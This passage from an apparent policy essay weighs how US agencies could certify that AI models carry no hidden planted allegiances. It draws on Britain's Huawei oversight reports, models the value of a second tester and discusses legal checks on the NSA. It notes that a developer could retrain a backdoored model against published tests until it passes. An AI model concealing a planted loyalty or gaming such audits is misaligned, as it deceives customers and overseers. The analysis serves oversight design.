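In its 2016 report the board advised the government that any risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". By July 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance".

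The main reason was that the centre could not show it was examining the right software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and another program converts it into the binary file that the equipment runs. The centre studied the source code, while British operators installed binaries supplied from China. To connect the two, the centre needed to convert the source code itself and get a matching binary. Huawei's own engineers could not do this reliably, and had managed a repeatable conversion for one of the four products chosen for a trial. The company had also been sending the centre only part of its source code, and every replacement package contained more.

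The board's 2019 report was harsher. The centre had evaluated 39 products during 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In software for 4G base stations, it found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating to 2006. Elsewhere in the code, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, and the board suspected some were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused these defects.

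Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the NCSC had not seen a credible plan. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei argued that finding the problems showed the arrangement was working, a view the NCSC shared. The level of assurance stayed the same in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices*. The 2021 report recorded real progress, including eight product versions whose source code the centre could match to the binaries, but found "no overall improvement" in engineering quality.

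#### Why the results came out

These reports embarrassed Huawei, the operators that had bought its equipment and the ministers who had allowed it. They may also have hindered GCHQ's own spying, because many foreign networks use Huawei equipment and each repaired flaw was one fewer way into them. But the centre reported its findings to the operators and to Huawei's engineers, so GCHQ could not easily keep a flaw secret for its own use. An American scheme could copy this rule by having examiners report to the developer and a civilian body at the same time as to the NSA.

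The board also published its reasons in detail, including counts of unsafe functions and outdated components, without telling attackers exactly where to find them. It said in 2018, 2019 and 2021 that it had no need for a confidential annex, so readers were getting its full assessment.

But Huawei was a foreign supplier, and British intelligence officers had little reason to protect its reputation. The case suggests that the NSA might be candid about a Chinese model. It is much weaker evidence of how either agency would treat an important domestic supplier or one of its own operations.

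The government, however, has not published the annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, which attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. By then the government had ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC had warned that new American sanctions would make some Huawei products harder to assess.

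One part of the centre's problem is easier for AI models, because an examiner can print a digital fingerprint of the weights file in the certificate, and a customer who runs the model on its own computers can check that its file matches. A customer who uses the model over the internet has to take the company's word that it is the same model. The other part, recreating the weights from the training data, is harder because it would mean repeating an enormously expensive training run, and small differences between computers could still change the result.

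The British scheme was also labour-intensive. About 40 vetted specialists worked on a single supplier. They aimed to examine each relevant product at least every two years, but AI companies often replace a model within months.

### A second tester

Adding a tester may be easier than moving one. In the made-up example of 10,000 models, if the NSA announces half of its findings, the models it passes still contain 140 allegiances, 80 that it missed and 60 that it kept quiet about.

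Suppose a second tester is as good as the NSA at finding allegiances, announces everything, and is no more or less likely to find an allegiance because the NSA has found or missed it. It catches 60 percent of the remaining 140, or 84. That leaves 56 among the 9,856 models with two passes, a chance of about 0.6 percent. The NSA's pass alone leaves 1.4 percent and the second tester's alone leaves 0.8 percent. If *a* and *b* are the chances that each tester finds and announces an allegiance, and *p* is the chance before testing, the general formula is

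*p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 1 − *p*]

With *p* = 0.02, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, the formula gives 0.0057. It does not hold if the testers use the same methods or report to the same superior.

| How the two testers are related | Allegiances left after two passes | Chance of an allegiance |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods, different superiors | 56 | 0.6% |
| Same methods, different superiors | 80 | 0.8% |
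| Different methods, same superior | 92 | 0.9% |
| Same methods, same superior | 140 | 1.4% |

In the second row, the second tester announces the 60 findings that the NSA kept quiet, but misses the same 80 allegiances that the NSA missed. In the third, the tester finds 48 of those 80, but the superior stops it from announcing the 60 that the NSA is withholding. In the last row, the second tester adds only a second signature.

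#### CAISI's independence

CAISI is the obvious American candidate for second tester, but it already has some of both problems. It develops tests with the NSA in the task force it chairs. Joint development makes sense for measuring whether a model could help build a weapon, because the agencies want comparable results. To test for hidden allegiances, CAISI and the NSA would do better to develop their methods separately and compare them afterwards.

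The shared superior is a more pressing worry. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who stopped CAISI's public reports in June, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Two months earlier, the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. Some officials blamed this on the administration's feud with Anthropic.

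In November, two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). Some people think the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, or about an eighth of the British institute's. But if the same White House office could tell both testers to stay silent, passing both tests would be little more reassuring than passing one.

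#### Other candidates

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The group objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps set the standard for powerful models and decides which models meet it. The research centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, and the agencies would keep the final decision.

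These centers could catch technical errors, but the Pentagon sponsors them, so they would be poor protection against a secret it wanted to keep. One of the proposed centers, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has worked closely with the NSA for decades.

Britain's AI Security Institute answers to a different government. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not supply Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Private auditors are an even weaker check, because a company can limit their access or stop using them.

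### Publishing the test methods

Published tests would help anyone who plants an allegiance in a model to hide it. A dishonest developer, for example, could run the tests on its own model and keep retraining until the model passed. The dispute over the White House's unpublished testing framework centers on a similar concern. Hickok, who opposes the secrecy, acknowledges that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing where the threshold lies or whether the government applies it consistently, and she thinks some developers without security clearances may not know either.

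A Semafor columnist agreed that the secrecy does not inspire confidence, but suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new models. That head start could help with both attack and defence, and he thought officials would want to keep it private anyway. His argument is reasonable for a hacking test, but customers might distrust the result because some of the secrecy would protect the offensive mission.

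The harm from publication depends on what the agency publishes. It could describe its methods, list the principals it tested for, and report how often it caught planted behaviours in research models, while keeping the test conversations secret and changing them regularly. A developer could still train against the general method, so publishing even this much would likely do some harm.

That loss may be worth accepting. In the worked example, an auditor that found only 40 percent of allegiances but announced them all left less risk than an agency that found 60 percent and announced half. So even if publication cut the agency's detection rate from 60 to 40 percent, customers would gain if outside checks led it to announce everything it found. Outside checks may not have that effect, because researchers can repeat a published test on an open-weight model but need the company's permission to repeat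 it on a closed one.

One technical compromise would be for the agency to publish a digital fingerprint of its secret test conversations on the day it issued a pass, then release the conversations a year later. Anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the agency had not altered them. If a court or a civilian agency had kept a copy of the model, independent researchers could then rerun the tests. Customers would learn of a false pass late, but the risk of being caught might discourage the agency from issuing one.

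### Legal duties

Congress could also require the NSA to report its findings, forbid anyone to plant an allegiance, and have the agency's inspector general check its records. The effects of these measures would differ across the four kinds of principal: a foreign state, a developer or its employee, the NSA or an allied service, and the American political leadership.

#### Reporting to Congress

Requiring the NSA to report every finding to the intelligence committees within, say, 30 days would work best where the agency might otherwise stay silent about a foreign state or a developer. The NSA would no longer be the only body that knew it had issued a false pass. Customers might still hear nothing, because the reports would be classified, so the law would also need to require a public count of all findings and of those withheld. The government has never published the number of vulnerabilities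 withheld under the equities process.

A duty to report test findings to the congressional intelligence committees would not uncover an allegiance that the examiners had missed or that the NSA had planted in the model and hidden from them. The law already requires the president to tell the committees about covert action, though in extraordinary cases he can tell only eight senior members of Congress. The reporting duty would add little to this if the people running the operation kept the model away from the examiners.

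How well the report works as a check on the political leadership depends largely on who reads it. The director sending it serves under the president, and a committee run by the president's party may not press him. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, so the committees would have more reason to press him for the next two years.

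#### A ban on planting allegiances

A ban can deter planting by making it riskier, but it does not detect it. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the ban, but it might deter a company or an employee, particularly if the law also protected and rewarded colleagues who reported violations.

American law forbids covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion, policies or the media in the United States. The NSA would probably break this rule if it planted a loyalty to an American politician in a model sold in the country. But the legal definition of covert action excludes operations whose main purpose is to collect intelligence, so the rule would not stop the agency from altering a model to spy on its users. Planting a loyalty aimed only at foreigners could also be lawful if the president approved it.

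Attempts to forbid tampering with commercial products have failed. In 2013 the Review Group recommended that the government not weaken generally available commercial software, but Obama did not make this a binding rule. In June 2014 the House of Representatives voted 293 to 123 to bar the NSA and the CIA from spending money to get companies to alter their products for surveillance. Congressional leaders dropped the measure from the final spending bill.

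In practice, American criminal law would not reach an allied service, though Congress could forbid the NSA to ask an ally to do what the NSA may not do itself. The political leadership would be hard to deter, because the president supervises federal prosecutors and can pardon anyone convicted of a federal crime.

#### The inspector general

The NSA's inspector general can demand records and question staff. Each year, the inspector general could compare what the examiners found with what the agency announced, and publish the share of findings announced without naming a model or a source. Customers could then estimate how candid the agency is, which they cannot do by counting passes. The review would reveal whether the agency had withheld findings about a foreign state or a developer, but it would not uncover allegiances that the NSA had failed to find.

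It is also the best of the three measures for catching the NSA. An inspector general could look for payments to an AI company, or ask why managers had left the agency off the list of principals to test for. But an investigator has to at least suspect that an operation exists before asking for its files, and an allied service's operation might leave no records at Fort Meade.

An inspector general is vulnerable to the political leadership because the president can dismiss them. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.
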